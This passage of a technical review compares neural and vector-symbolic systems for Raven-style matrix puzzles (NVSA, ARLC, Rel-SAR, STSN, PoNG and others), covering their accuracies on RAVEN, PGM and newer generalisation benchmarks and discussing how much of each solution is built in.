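| NVSA | 99.2%, 12.6 minutes | 96.9%, 63 minutes | 99.6%, 18.5 minutes |

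"A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices" describes NVSA as two orders of magnitude faster, but this holds only on 3x3Grid and only against the full search. In that comparison, NVSA was 244 times as fast, taking about 2 seconds per problem instead of almost 8 minutes. Compared with PrAE as published, it was 10 times as fast on 3x3Grid and about 13 times slower on the other two configurations.

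NVSA scored 87.7% on RAVEN and 88.1% on Balanced-RAVEN when working from images. Like PrAE, it learned from correct answers and rule labels. It used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet photographs, with a separate network for each figure configuration. For comparison, Hersche and colleagues also trained SCL separately on each configuration. It reached 84.3%, well below the published 95.0% for SCL trained on all configurations together.

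NVSA's accuracy was 54.3% on 3x3Grid and 67.1% on Out-InGrid. Training with attribute labels raised these scores to 97.1% and 96.4%, and the overall score to 99.0%. The built-in rules were therefore sufficient for nearly every problem, and the difficulty was in learning to recognise grids of objects from answers and rule labels alone.

NVSA also scored 68.3% on PGM. Hersche and colleagues consider this competitive with their reproduction of MRNet, but the originally published MRNet score for the neutral regime was 93.4%.

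### Learning the rules from examples

Two years later, Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures*, criticised NVSA for requiring "complete knowledge of the problem". Their system, Learn-VRF, starts with a template instead of finished rules. Because binding acts like addition, one can write the template in ordinary numbers:

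missing value = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃) − (*c*₄ + *c*₅ + *c*₆)

Each *c* is the value in one of the context panels, or zero. If the first row contains the values *a*, *b* and *c*, and the third row starts with *p* and *q*, the template can express all four kinds of rule in RAVEN:

| Rule | Missing value | In the worked problem |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | *q* | – |
| Addition | *p* + *q* | – |
| Progression | *q* + (*q* − *p*) | 4 + (4 − 3) = 5 shapes |
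| Distribution of three | (*a* + *b* + *c*) − (*p* + *q*) | (4 + 3 + 5) − (3 + 5) = 4 sides |

Learn-VRF learns five formulas at once. Each term in a formula starts as a mixture of all the panels, and training gradually shifts the weights towards the useful panels. Learn-VRF selects the formula for a problem by measuring how well each one predicts the third panel in the first two rows.

People can read the formulas it learns. One of them simplifies to *p* + (*c* − *a*), which adds the total change across row 1 to the first value in row 3. In the worked problem, this gives 3 + (3 − 1) = 5 shapes. The formula is correct for progression, though it differs from the one the researchers had written.

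Learn-VRF takes the attributes of every panel from the dataset's files instead of processing images. It is trained with the correct answers but no rule labels. It reached 84.1% on Balanced-RAVEN, and 81.0% after a single pass through the training data. Ordinary MLPs that received the same attributes did slightly better, at 87.1%.

The template's advantage appeared when Hersche and colleagues removed one combination of rule and attribute from the training problems and tested on it. Learn-VRF scored at least 98.8% on each of the 11 combinations they tried, all on the Center configuration, while the MLPs scored between 14.8% and 75.0%.

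Learn-VRF has separate formulas for each row and doesn't require them to express the same rule. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2024) corrected this in *Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations* with a successor called ARLC. Its formulas refer to "the first panel of this row" or "the first panel of another row", so one set works for all three rows.

ARLC also has twelve terms in its template instead of six, because short formulas can fail to distinguish two rules. Suppose the first two rows are 9, 0, 9 and 6, 3, 9. Both follow addition, but each sums to 18, so the formula for a distribution of three also predicts their last values correctly. If the third row starts with 3 and 2, addition gives 5 and the other formula gives 13. Camposampiero and colleagues propose using the extra terms to check whether a row and the first column have the same sum, as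 they must in a distribution of three. In this example, the first column also sums to 18, so the check would have to use the second column.

ARLC has five formulas with twelve terms each and eight weights per term, for a total of only 480 adjustable weights. It learned from the 2x2Grid configuration alone and averaged 92.4% over all seven, again from given attributes. A version with hand-programmed rules also scored 92.4%, and further training raised its score to 92.6%. PrAE's 71.1% also came from training on 2x2Grid alone, so comparing it with NVSA, which trained on every configuration, is unfair to PrAE.

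Most of ARLC's errors were on configurations with grids, because three of RAVEN's position rules do not fit the template. Progression moves every object along by one place, and an object that leaves the end of the grid returns at the start. Addition fills every place occupied in either of the first two panels, and subtraction keeps only the places occupied in the first panel but not the second. These rules apply to individual places, while ARLC's formulas treat a panel's arrangement as a single value.

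### Different vectors for different relations

*Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Rel-SAR, which uses several kinds of vector to handle the rules on position. Numeric vectors work like those in NVSA. Circular vectors repeat after a fixed number of steps, so on a 3×3 grid the place after the ninth is the first. Boolean vectors repeat after two steps and represent true and false, or occupied and empty places.

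Rel-SAR has one general function for numerical relations and one for logical relations, instead of a formula for each rule. The numerical function multiplies the values in a row by adjustable factors and adds the results. Factors of −1 and 1 for neighbouring panels give the step of a progression, while three factors of 1 give the sum of the row, which is the same in every row of a distribution of three. A small network outputs the factors for each problem, and Rel-SAR selects the relation whose results agree best across the rows.

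The table gives accuracies on Balanced-RAVEN. PrAE's scores are from the rerun, and the systems in the last two columns received the attributes instead of images.

| Configuration | PrAE | NVSA | Rel-SAR | ARLC, given attributes | Rel-SAR, given attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.1% | 88.1% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 99.2% |
| Center | 83.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| 2x2Grid | 82.9% | 96.2% | 97.1% | 83.4% | 98.3% |
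| 3x3Grid | 47.4% | 54.3% | 98.1% | 80.0% | 97.7% |
| Left-Right | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Up-Down | 94.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Out-InCenter | 56.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Out-InGrid | 37.4% | 67.1% | 90.9% | 89.4% | 98.8% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the gains on the grid configurations to their new representations of position. The comparison with ARLC supports this, since both systems were given the attributes but ARLC lacked the rules on position. However, NVSA's rules already solved 97.1% of the 3x3Grid problems once its image network had trained on attribute labels, so Rel-SAR probably outperforms NVSA because it learns the attributes better. For example, it uses the larger ResNet-50 and vectors of 3,000 entries. Like NVSA, Rel-SAR trains on answers and rule labels, and adding attribute labels raised its score by only 0.1 points.

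ALANS, another system from PrAE's developers, replaces the written rules with trainable matrices. It reached 78.5% from images, according to Sun and colleagues.

Binding makes it hard to recognise new combinations of features. The random vector for a black square is unrelated to the one for a black triangle, so learning to produce one does not help a network produce the other. When certain combinations of type and size were missing from training, NVSA's image network recognised none of them. Rel-SAR did no better with random vectors. When neighbouring values had more similar vectors, it recognised 13.9% of new combinations of type and size and 89.5% of new combinations of type and colour.

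Rel-SAR also transferred its rules less reliably than Learn-VRF and ARLC. On combinations of rule and attribute missing from training, it scored at least 97.9% for type and size, but between 70.7% and 96.8% for colour. Sun and colleagues suspect that the small network that proposes the factors works poorly with colour's wider range of values.

### Slot attention and the Slot Transformer Scoring Network

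All these systems start with a list of attributes and their possible values. In *Learning to Reason over Visual Objects*, Mondal, Webb and Cohen (2023) tested whether a network could do as well with the more general assumption that pictures consist of objects. They used slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues published in 2020.

A convolutional network first turns a panel into a grid of locations, each with its own list of numbers. A fixed number of slots, which are also lists of numbers, start with random values, and the locations are divided among them. With two slots, if a location matches the first with a score of 2 and the second with a score of 0, a softmax gives about 88% of it to the first slot and 12% to the second. Each slot then updates its numbers using an average of the locations, weighted by its share of each. After several rounds, a slot usually covers a single object.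 A second network redraws the panel by combining a separate picture from each slot. Training reduces the difference between the redrawn panel and the original, without using labels for where the objects are.

The Slot Transformer Scoring Network (STSN) takes the slots of the eight context panels and one candidate, rescales their features relative to the rest of the problem, and marks each slot with its panel's row and column. A Transformer then compares the slots and scores the candidate. STSN learns by predicting the correct answer and reconstructing the panels, without rule labels.

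STSN's best of five runs scored 95.7% on Balanced-RAVEN, hardly better than the 95.5% SCL reached with the same rescaling, dropout and augmentation. In PGM's neutral regime, STSN scored 98.2%, close to MLRN's 98.0%. On interpolation, it scored 78.5%, 10 points above the previous best, MRNet.

STSN is unusual in doing well on both PGM and Balanced-RAVEN. When Mondal and colleagues trained MLRN on Balanced-RAVEN, it scored only 29.8%. They suggest that MLRN's design may be too closely adapted to PGM, though Balanced-RAVEN also has far fewer training problems.

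On extrapolation, STSN reached only 20.4%. Its slot attention had also been trained to redraw panels from the neutral regime, so it had encountered the sizes and shades in the extrapolation test, but the Transformer had not. Barrett and colleagues had suspected that networks fail on extrapolation because they cannot process unfamiliar values. This result suggests that learning to redraw those values is not enough, and that the part of the network that compares them also has to generalise.

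Mondal and colleagues also made a new dataset, CLEVR-Matrices, with realistic drawings of cubes, spheres and cylinders that can overlap. STSN solved 99.6% of these problems, SCL 70.5% and MLRN 30.8%.

Replacing the slots with a single average over each panel lowered accuracy on Balanced-RAVEN from 93.4% to 71.0% (both without dropout). The drop was 37 points on Out-InGrid and 25 on 3x3Grid, but only 8 on Center, where each panel has one object. This pattern would be expected if the slots help by separating objects. But a single average also blurs the whole panel, so the test cannot show whether dividing the panel in some other way would work as well as dividing it into objects.

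When training gave less weight to redrawing the panels, the slots began to combine several objects, and accuracy fell from 95.7% to 90.1%. With very little weight, the redrawings no longer resembled the panels, and accuracy was 74.2%. Slots do not improve every network, however. SCL scored 90.4% with slot attention, about 5 points less than without it.

### Slot Abstractors

STSN's Transformer works with the features of the objects themselves, so it can learn rules that hold only for familiar features. Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024), in *Slot Abstractors*, restricted what reaches the later layers. Their model splits each slot into features *z*, such as colour and shape, and a position. Its main operation is

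*s*′ = softmax( (*zW*₁)(*zW*₂)ᵀ / √*D* ) *sW*₃

where *s* starts as the positions of the objects, the *W*s are learned weights and *D* is the length of each list. The softmax contains comparisons between the features of every two slots. These comparisons determine how the positions mix, but the features themselves go no further. Take a row with two black objects and a white one, and another with two dark grey objects and a light grey one. In both, the first two match and the third differs, so the later layers can receive almost the same input.

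OCRA, an earlier model based on the same principle, computed a separate embedding for every pair of objects and then compared the pairs. A PGM problem can fill 144 slots, which makes over 20,000 pairs, and OCRA could not process even one problem in 80 gigabytes of memory. The Slot Abstractor compares single slots and needs much less memory.

The table compares its accuracy on PGM with that of STSN and PredRNet, a 2023 network that uses the errors of its own predictions. All three were trained without rule labels. A dash means no score is available.

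| Regime | STSN | PredRNet | Slot Abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 98.2% | 97.4% | 91.5% |
| Interpolation | 78.5% | 70.5% | 91.6% |
| Held-out pairs of triples | – | 67.8% | 78.3% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | – | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Extrapolation | 20.4% | 19.7% | 39.3% |
| Held-out triples | – | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| Held-out line-type | – | 27.3% | 16.7% |
| Held-out shape-colour | – | 13.1% | 14.3% |

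The Slot Abstractor averaged 51.9% over the eight regimes, compared with 47.8% for PredRNet. It did as well on interpolation as in the neutral regime, which no earlier network with a high neutral score had achieved. This may be partly because its slot attention was trained on panels from the neutral regime, which included the test values. STSN had no such exposure on interpolation but did on extrapolation, so the Slot Abstractor's 19-point lead over STSN on extrapolation is better evidence for its way of comparing objects.

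That way of comparing objects did not help with attributes that no rule governed in training. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that some scores, especially on extrapolation, are well below what they would expect of people.

The Slot Abstractor needed less data than STSN. With 20% of the neutral training set, or 240,000 problems, it reached 71.3% accuracy, while STSN reached 53.4%. With the full set, STSN was ahead by almost 7 percentage points.

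Mondal and colleagues tested the parts of the model on simpler tasks, with only five of 100 characters used in training and the other 95 in the test. One version replaced the slots with the cells of a 4×4 grid. Another used ordinary attention, which passed on the features of the objects.

| Task | Complete model | Grid cells instead of slots | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 96.4% | 89.3% | 80.0% |
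| Matching pairs by their relation | 91.6% | 49.9% | 58.2% |
| Distribution of three | 95.2% | 89.1% | 43.9% |
| Identity rules | 96.4% | 86.1% | 60.0% |

The grid is a better control than the single average used in the STSN test because it keeps the panel divided into parts. Slots still helped on all four tasks, but the restriction on features mattered more on three of them. The evidence for slots on matrix problems is more limited because Mondal and colleagues did not repeat this test on PGM or try the model on Balanced-RAVEN.

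### How much of the solution is built in

A critic can object that PrAE and NVSA start with the attributes and rules that people have to work out for themselves, so the models mainly have to learn to recognise simple shapes.

| System | Built in | Learned from | Balanced-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrAE | Attributes, their values, all rules | Images, answers, rule labels | 71.1% |
| NVSA | Attributes, their values, all rules, figure configuration | Images, answers, rule labels, photographs | 88.1% |
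| Learn-VRF | Numeric code for attributes, six-term template | True attributes, answers | 84.1% |
| ARLC | Numeric code for attributes, twelve-term template | True attributes, answers | 92.4% |
| Rel-SAR | Attributes, their values, numerical and logical functions | Images, answers, rule labels | 98.0% |
| STSN | Number of slots, rows and columns | Images, answers | 95.7% |
| Slot Abstractor | Number of slots, separate positions, restriction on features | Images, answers | – |

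Hersche and colleagues defend NVSA by pointing out that people can inspect and control its reasoning, and that its design prevents it from using RAVEN's shortcut. These advantages matter to anyone who wants a reliable solver, but they do not answer the objection, because a program's ability to select from four kinds of rule is not evidence that it could discover a new kind.

Learn-VRF and ARLC partly replace hand-written rules with rules learned from examples. ARLC did as well with learned rules as with programmed ones. But its template allows only addition and subtraction of values from the grid, and its code turns each attribute into numbers that can be meaningfully added and subtracted. MLPs without this template did about as well on familiar combinations of rule and attribute, but far worse on new ones. ARLC's ability to transfer rules therefore came largely from the template, and it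 could not learn the position rules that did not fit the template.

Mondal and colleagues extend the criticism to neural networks. SCL assumes that each rule stays within one attribute, and MRNet assumes that rules run along rows and columns. STSN makes neither assumption and matched or exceeded both models. It also did better than SCL on a set of analogies in which a progression might affect colour in one row and size in another. Because it assumes less, STSN has to learn the rules from tens of thousands of problems or more, and what it learned did not carry over to PGM's extrapolation regime.

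Built-in rules can also be too specific to one dataset to cover another. Rel-SAR's logical function can express all of RAVEN's logical rules but not XOR, which is one of PGM's five relations. Sun and colleagues worked out a longer function that includes XOR, but used the shorter one in their experiments because RAVEN has no XOR rule.

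## Tests on unseen rules and attributes, since 2024

By 2023, several networks solved more than 95% of the problems in Balanced-RAVEN, where test problems have the same mix of rules as training problems. PGM's regimes are harder but need far more computation. Małkiński and Mańdziuk therefore built two new datasets from Balanced-RAVEN in 2024, one with held-out attributes and one with an added layer of lines. Two studies from 2025 withheld rules from training instead. *I-RAVEN-X* (2025) tests generalisation in language models.

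### A-I-RAVEN

Attributeless-I-RAVEN, or A-I-RAVEN, has ten regimes. In each, one or two attributes follow the same rule in every training problem and a different rule in every test problem.

| Regimes | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| A/Color, A/Position, A/Size, A/Type | The named attribute is constant along each row | It follows one of the other three rules |
| A/ColorSize, A/ColorType, A/SizeType | Both named attributes are constant | Both follow other rules |
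| A/Color-Progression, A/Color-Arithmetic, A/Color-DistributeThree | Colour follows the named rule | Colour follows one of the other three rules |

The remaining attributes can follow any rule. In A/Color, for example, a network learns progressions in size and type but has to apply them to colour for the first time in the test. A/Position also covers number, because the two attributes depend on each other. The ten regimes together contain 700,000 problems, about half as many as one PGM regime.

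During training on A/Color, a candidate of the wrong colour breaks the constant rule, so colour helps determine the answer, unlike in PGM's held-out shape-colour regime. A network therefore has to distinguish colours. It can find the right one in training by copying the neighbouring panel's colour, but copying gives the wrong colour in the test.

As in Wu and colleagues' test of SCL on held-out rules, the other rules eliminate many answers. If the answer sets follow the simple tree from the section on Balanced-RAVEN, a network that applies every rule except those on the held-out attribute, then guesses among the remaining answers, would score 50% on Center and 55% on Left-Right. With two held-out attributes, it would score 25% and 27.5%. It would score lower if it copied the old value instead of guessing.

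### Results for 13 networks

Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained 13 networks with sparse rule labels and averaged the results of three runs of each. They included DRNet, from 2024, which merges the outputs of two image encoders and includes a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches. They also included CPCNet, from 2023, which learns to align its description of how the panels look with its description of the concepts they share.

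| Network | Balanced-RAVEN | A/Color | A/Position | A/Size | A/Type | I-RAVEN-Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRNet | 90.9% | 70.0% | 77.5% | 54.3% | 44.3% | 83.9% |
| Rel-Base | 89.6% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 51.1% | 44.1% | 84.9% |
| PredRNet | 88.8% | 59.4% | 73.7% | 47.5% | 40.2% | 59.2% |
| MRNet | 86.7% | 33.6% | 62.6% | 20.6% | 19.4% | 79.5% |
| SCL | 83.4% | 65.1% | 76.7% | 65.6% | 49.5% | 80.9% |
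| CPCNet | 70.4% | 51.2% | 68.3% | 43.5% | 38.6% | 66.6% |
| STSN | 59.0% | 39.3% | 36.1% | 38.4% | 39.1% | 48.7% |
| SRAN | 58.2% | 38.3% | 56.9% | 34.4% | 30.7% | 57.8% |
| CoPINet | 43.2% | 32.5% | 41.3% | 21.8% | 19.8% | 41.1% |
| LSTM | 27.5% | 17.0% | 24.0% | 13.6% | 14.5% | 28.9% |
| ALANS | 27.0% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 23.3% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| PrAE | 19.5% | 47.9% | 68.2% | 41.3% | 37.0% | 33.2% |
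| WReN | 18.4% | 16.9% | 17.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 25.7% |

SCL had the highest average over the ten regimes (56.3%), ahead of DRNet (54.8%) and Rel-Base (54.1%). DRNet has about 40 times as many weights as this version of SCL.

The best networks learned their training problems well. On A/Type, SCL solved 95.9% of the validation problems but only 49.5% of the test problems, and MRNet fell from 93.0% to 19.4%. No network reached the 50% on A/Type that a network would get by ignoring the held-out attribute and guessing. Three networks scored clearly above 50% on A/Color, as did SCL on A/Size.

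The A/Position scores overstate generalization because position cannot change in the four configurations with a single object per component, so these problems contain nothing new. DRNet solved at least 97% of them, but only 41.8% of those in 2x2Grid, 41.3% in 3x3Grid and 65.4% in Out-InGrid.

The shared set-up also suited some networks poorly. CPCNet's designers reported 98.5% on Balanced-RAVEN and STSN's designers reported 95.7%, both far above the averages in the table. STSN's three runs varied widely, and on A/SizeType it stayed at chance level even on the validation set. The two networks' low scores are therefore weak evidence that their designs generalise poorly.

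### I-RAVEN-Mesh

The second dataset, I-RAVEN-Mesh, adds one to 12 lines over each Balanced-RAVEN panel, along the inner and outer edges of a 2×2 grid. Either the number of lines or their position follows one of the four rules. For instance, a progression in position rotates the pattern by 90 degrees from panel to panel. At least one wrong answer differs from the correct one only in its lines, so a solver that ignores the lines can be right at most half the time.

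Małkiński and Mańdziuk used the dataset to test whether training a network on Balanced-RAVEN first helps it learn the extended puzzles. When the networks then trained on 1/64 of the new training set, about 656 problems, the earlier training raised accuracy by 50.6 points for DRNet, 34.8 for SCL, 29.6 for STSN and 23.4 for PredRNet. The other five networks tested each gained less than 15 points. With the full training set, the gains were 9.0 points for DRNet, 5.9 for SCL, 18.8 for STSN and 20.5 for PredRNet.

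The researchers take these gains as evidence that the four networks can reuse knowledge. Some of that reuse is easy, because every problem still contains the familiar shapes, and a network that already handles them can rule out many answers. Showing that a network transfers a rule from shapes to lines would require measuring its accuracy on the lines separately.

### PoNG

In 2025 Małkiński and Mańdziuk introduced Pathways of Normalized Group Convolution (PoNG), a network with 3.1 million weights. A convolutional encoder similar to Rel-Base's turns each panel into an embedding and adds a label for its position. PoNG then stacks the nine embeddings of a completed grid and passes them through three reasoning blocks. Each block has four parallel pathways, and the block adds up their outputs:

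1. The first pathway combines the nine panels' values at a single position in the embeddings.
2. The second does the same but also takes in neighbouring positions.
3. The third splits the stack into groups, applies the same convolution to each and adds the results. In the first block, the groups are the three rows of the grid.
4. The fourth applies a shared convolution to pairs of groups, so in the first block it compares two rows at a time.

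The "group convolution" in PoNG's name refers to applying the same weights to every group. The third and fourth pathways also normalise their results by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the values were sizes 2, 3 and 4, they would become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so would 7, 8 and 9. Later layers would then receive the same pattern for a progression among small sizes as for one among large sizes. PoNG normalises learned features instead of actual sizes, so the effect is less exact.

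A small network scores each candidate from its final embedding. During training, two more outputs predict the rules. One uses the sum of all eight candidates' embeddings, and the other weights them by the probability PoNG assigns to each answer.

PoNG scored 95.9% on Balanced-RAVEN and 89.3% on I-RAVEN-Mesh, more than any of the 13 networks tested under the common set-up. CPCNet, DRNet and PredRNet have higher published scores on Balanced-RAVEN, between 96.5% and 98.5%, but their designers obtained these with their own set-ups. PoNG also led in nine of the ten A-I-RAVEN regimes.

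| Regime | Best of the 13 networks | PoNG |
|---|---|---|
| A/Color | 70.0% (DRNet) | 80.3% |
| A/Position | 77.5% (DRNet) | 79.3% |
| A/Size | 65.6% (SCL) | 73.5% |
| A/Type | 49.5% (SCL) | 59.4% |
| A/ColorSize | 40.8% (SCL) | 44.7% |
| A/ColorType | 32.0% (SCL) | 34.3% |
| A/SizeType | 33.5% (SCL) | 32.1% |
| A/Color-Progression | 75.6% (SCL) | 81.4% |
| A/Color-Arithmetic | 66.7% (DRNet) | 70.0% |
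| A/Color-DistributeThree | 65.7% (Rel-Base) | 81.3% |

On A/Color and A/Size, PoNG scores well above the 50% to 55% that a network could get by ignoring the held-out attribute, so it probably transferred many rules. It did much worse with two held-out attributes, where ignoring both would already give about 25%.

Removing parts of PoNG gave mixed evidence about why it works. Without the two group pathways, accuracy fell by 5.5 points on A/Type, where it varied by more than that between runs, and by less than two points on the other datasets in the test. Removing the two plain pathways lowered accuracy by about 15 points on both A/Size and I-RAVEN-Mesh. Normalisation made almost no difference on Balanced-RAVEN but added 4.9 points on A/Color and 6.9 on A/Size. Training without rule labels lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 32.7% on I-RAVEN-Mesh and by between 4 and 10 points on the four main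 A-I-RAVEN regimes.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk also tested PoNG on analogies between photographs, using an image network trained on other photographs as its encoder. It chose the right photograph out of four 92.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the best earlier method. When the wrong answers were harder to rule out, it scored 70.5%, compared with 54.9%. On a set of synthetic analogies with its own held-out regimes, PoNG averaged 84%, one percentage point less than PredRNet.

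### SimplifiedRPM

Shang and colleagues designed SimplifiedRPM to prevent networks from relying on familiar rules. Each problem shows a sample row of three panels and two further rows, and the task is to pick the row that follows the same rule as the sample. Random guessing is therefore right half the time. Every row follows exactly one of 40 rules, each of which pairs one of ten relations (constant, four progressions, addition, subtraction, AND, OR and XOR) with one of four attributes (shape, size, shade, and number or position).

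The researchers withheld five rules at random, no two with the same relation, and trained each network to identify which of the other 35 rules a row follows. They then discarded the layer that identifies the rule and used the list of numbers the network computes for each row. The row whose list was closer to the sample's counted as the network's answer. They repeated this for 15 random splits, with 500 problems for each of the 20 ordered pairs of withheld rules.

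All four networks did better than chance on the held-out rules. SCL made the fewest errors, followed by a Vision Transformer, while WReN and ResNet-50 did worst, with similar error rates. Arithmetic relations were the hardest for WReN and the Vision Transformer to transfer to another attribute, even though all four networks classified arithmetic rules much more accurately than logical ones when trained on those rules.

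Shang and colleagues also gave 130 of the problems, covering 13 pairs of rules, to 25 people online. People answered wrongly 27.0% of the time, and SCL 26.8%. People's error rates ranged from 11% for a falling number of shapes to 51% for XOR on position. SCL tended to make more errors on the pairs where people made more errors (a rank correlation of 0.62) and on the pairs that took people longer (0.90). None of the other networks showed a significant positive correlation.

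The nearly identical overall error is weaker evidence of a similarity than it looks, because SCL had trained on 350,000 labelled rows, whereas the participants had only three practice problems and whatever they had learned in everyday life. The correlations are better evidence, though they rest on only 13 pairs.

### A geometric account

To explain the differences between networks, Shang and colleagues treated each row's list of numbers as a point in a high-dimensional space. Rows that follow the same rule form a cloud of points. An error occurs when a sample row's point lies closer to a point from another rule's cloud than to a second point from its own.

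A theory originally developed for object recognition estimates the error rate from a few properties of the two clouds. Leaving out minor terms,

SNR = (signal + bias) / √(1/*D* + overlap)

The error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds this signal-to-noise ratio. It is 50% at a ratio of 0, about 16% at 1 and about 2% at 2.

- Signal is the squared distance between the clouds' centres, relative to the size of the sample's cloud.
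- Bias is positive if the other rule's cloud is larger than the sample's, since its points then tend to lie further away.
- *D* measures how many directions the sample's cloud spreads in. A cloud that spreads equally in ten directions has a *D* of 10. A larger *D* makes the distances between its points more uniform.
- Overlap measures how far the clouds spread along the line between their centres, where they can run into each other.

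The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones for all four networks. Training moved the centres of the held-out rules' clouds further apart in every network, most of all in SCL. It also increased *D* and reduced overlap in the other three networks, but in SCL it reduced *D* and increased overlap. On this account, SCL generalises best because it separates the centres enough to outweigh its less favourable cloud shapes. In WReN, the rules stopped becoming easier to separate after the step that adds up the results for pairs of panels.

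Shang and colleagues propose that training compresses the clouds of all rules, including unseen ones, into the few directions that best separate the 35 training rules. This would both raise signal and lower *D*. The evidence for SCL is strong, with a correlation of −0.77 between signal and *D* during training. For ResNet-50 the correlation was only −0.12, so the effect is probably less general than they suggest.

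The formula can describe why a trained network confuses two rules, but it uses the clouds of the held-out rules, so one cannot compute it from the training rules alone. A more demanding test trained SCL to maximise the ratio directly on the training rules. *D* rose and overlap fell as intended, but the error on held-out rules was 16.2%, not significantly different from ordinary training. This may be because the signal was slightly weaker.

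### Leaving out a whole rule

In A-I-RAVEN and SimplifiedRPM, the network sees every relation, or a similar one, applied to some attribute during training. *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Li, 2025) tested networks trained without any such examples. One training set excluded every Balanced-RAVEN problem in which any attribute follows a progression, and another also excluded every problem with arithmetic.

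Li trained CoPINet and DCNet on the images, and a Transformer on text that lists the type, size, colour and angle of each object. The Transformer writes out a description of the missing panel. The table shows how often each model chose the right answer.

| Model | Without progression: seen rules | Without progression: unseen rule | Without both: seen rules | Without both: unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
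| Transformer, text | 92.6% | 47.0% | 93.4% | 31.5% |
| CoPINet, images | 58.5% | 30.3% | 72.8% | 16.1% |
| DCNet, images | 56.9% | 36.4% | 77.4% | 23.9% |

Accuracy on unseen rules was at most about two thirds of the accuracy on seen rules. CoPINet and DCNet did better on seen rules when two rules were missing, which Li attributes to the simpler set of rules that remained.

The Transformer's descriptions were often nearly right. On Center problems, with progression left out of training, it chose the correct answer 45.3% of the time, although Li reports that 96.9% of the individual numbers in its descriptions were correct. The 96.9% is probably a misprint, since Li also gives an error rate of 13.1% for these numbers, which implies 86.9%. Either way, one wrong number can lead the model to the wrong answer, because many candidates differ in a single attribute.

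Li concludes that the models rely on memorisation and local pattern matching. The models did fail to infer an unfamiliar rule from two example rows. But training without examples of progression gives a model no basis for choosing it over other continuations, so this failure doesn't show whether the models understood the rules they had learned.

DCNet scored 93.6% on RAVEN, but in this study it reached only 56.9% on familiar rules in Balanced-RAVEN when progression was missing from training. The smaller training set may explain part of the difference, but RAVEN's flawed answer sets probably account for much of it.

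### New values and new uses of a rule

Purpose-built networks still fail in some of PGM's regimes. *Triple-CFN* (2024) reports scores of up to 98.0% in both regimes that recombine familiar parts, matching the network in *Johnny*. The table compares PoNG's scores with the highest from these papers, Mondal and colleagues, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk's 2025 comparison.

| Regime | Highest score | PoNG |
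|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 99.1% (DRNet) | 98.1% |
| Held-out pairs of triples | 98.0% (Triple-CFN, *Johnny*) | 97.7% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 98.0% (Triple-CFN, *Johnny*) | 92.1% |
| Interpolation | 91.6% (Slot Abstractor) | 75.2% |
| Held-out triples | 48.8% (DRNet) | 46.1% |
| Extrapolation | 39.3% (Slot Abstractor) | 19.9% |
| Held-out line-type | 30.1% (MRNet) | 16.9% |
| Held-out shape-colour | 16.9% (MRNet) | 12.6% |

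DRNet averaged 58.3% over all eight regimes and PoNG 57.3%. On held-out pairs of triples, PoNG scored 19 points higher than the Slot Abstractor, perhaps largely because it had rule labels and the Slot Abstractor did not. Such labels had raised MXGNet's score in the same regime by 21 points.

A network can fail these tests because it does not recognise a new value or because it does not apply a known rule in a new place. Held-out triples mostly test for the second failure, since every size, shade and relation is familiar. Extrapolation requires a network to process new values before it can apply any rule to them. In line with this difference, PoNG's normalisation helped with familiar colours and sizes under new rules, but the network scored only 19.9% on extrapolation, even though discarding absolute magnitudes should in principle make new values easier to handle.

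Testing models that receive the attributes directly can isolate failures to apply a rule. Hersche and colleagues compared Learn-VRF with MLPs that were given the true attributes of every panel. The MLPs never scored above 75.0% when a familiar rule governed a new attribute, and these errors could not have come from misreading the images.

PrAE, by contrast, has built-in rules that apply to every attribute. Its accuracy still fell by 13 points from validation to test on A/Color and by 24 on A/Type, so the image network probably caused the drop. When colour followed a progression in training instead of staying constant, accuracy fell by only 3 points. To recognise a constant colour, the image network only has to give equal shades the same label, whereas a progression requires it to learn the order of the shades. This explanation is tentative because PrAE trained erratically in this set-up and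 scored 19.5% on Balanced-RAVEN itself.

The same reasoning may partly explain why PoNG scores 80.3% on A/Color but 12.6% on PGM's held-out shape-colour test, since only A/Color requires a network to distinguish shape colours during training. But A/Color is also easier, because most PGM problems have no second rule to eliminate wrong answers.

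## Language, vision and video models on matrix problems, 2023 to 2026

All the networks described so far trained on thousands of matrix problems before testing. General-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Gemini trained on huge amounts of text, and many also on images. Researchers test them by giving them a puzzle and asking for the answer, which is closer to how people take Raven's test. But their training data may include published puzzles and their answers.

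### Matrices written as digits

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Early language models could process only text, so in 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu translated matrix problems into "digit matrices". These replace each drawing with a set of numbers for attributes such as type, size and colour, while keeping the relations between the panels the same (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026, *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*). The worked problem in the first section has this form, with (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 5) as its first row.

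Webb and colleagues translated matrix problems into text and found that language models chose the right completion about as often as people did. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but later studies use the same translation.

When panels are written as digits, a solver no longer has to find the objects in a panel, tell similar shades apart or decide which properties to consider. Digits also make correspondence finding trivial, which Carpenter and colleagues counted among the difficulties of Raven's test, because the second number in every panel stands for the same attribute. The solver still has to find the rules and apply them, and unlike RAVEN's symbolic solver, a language model does not get a list of the possible rules.

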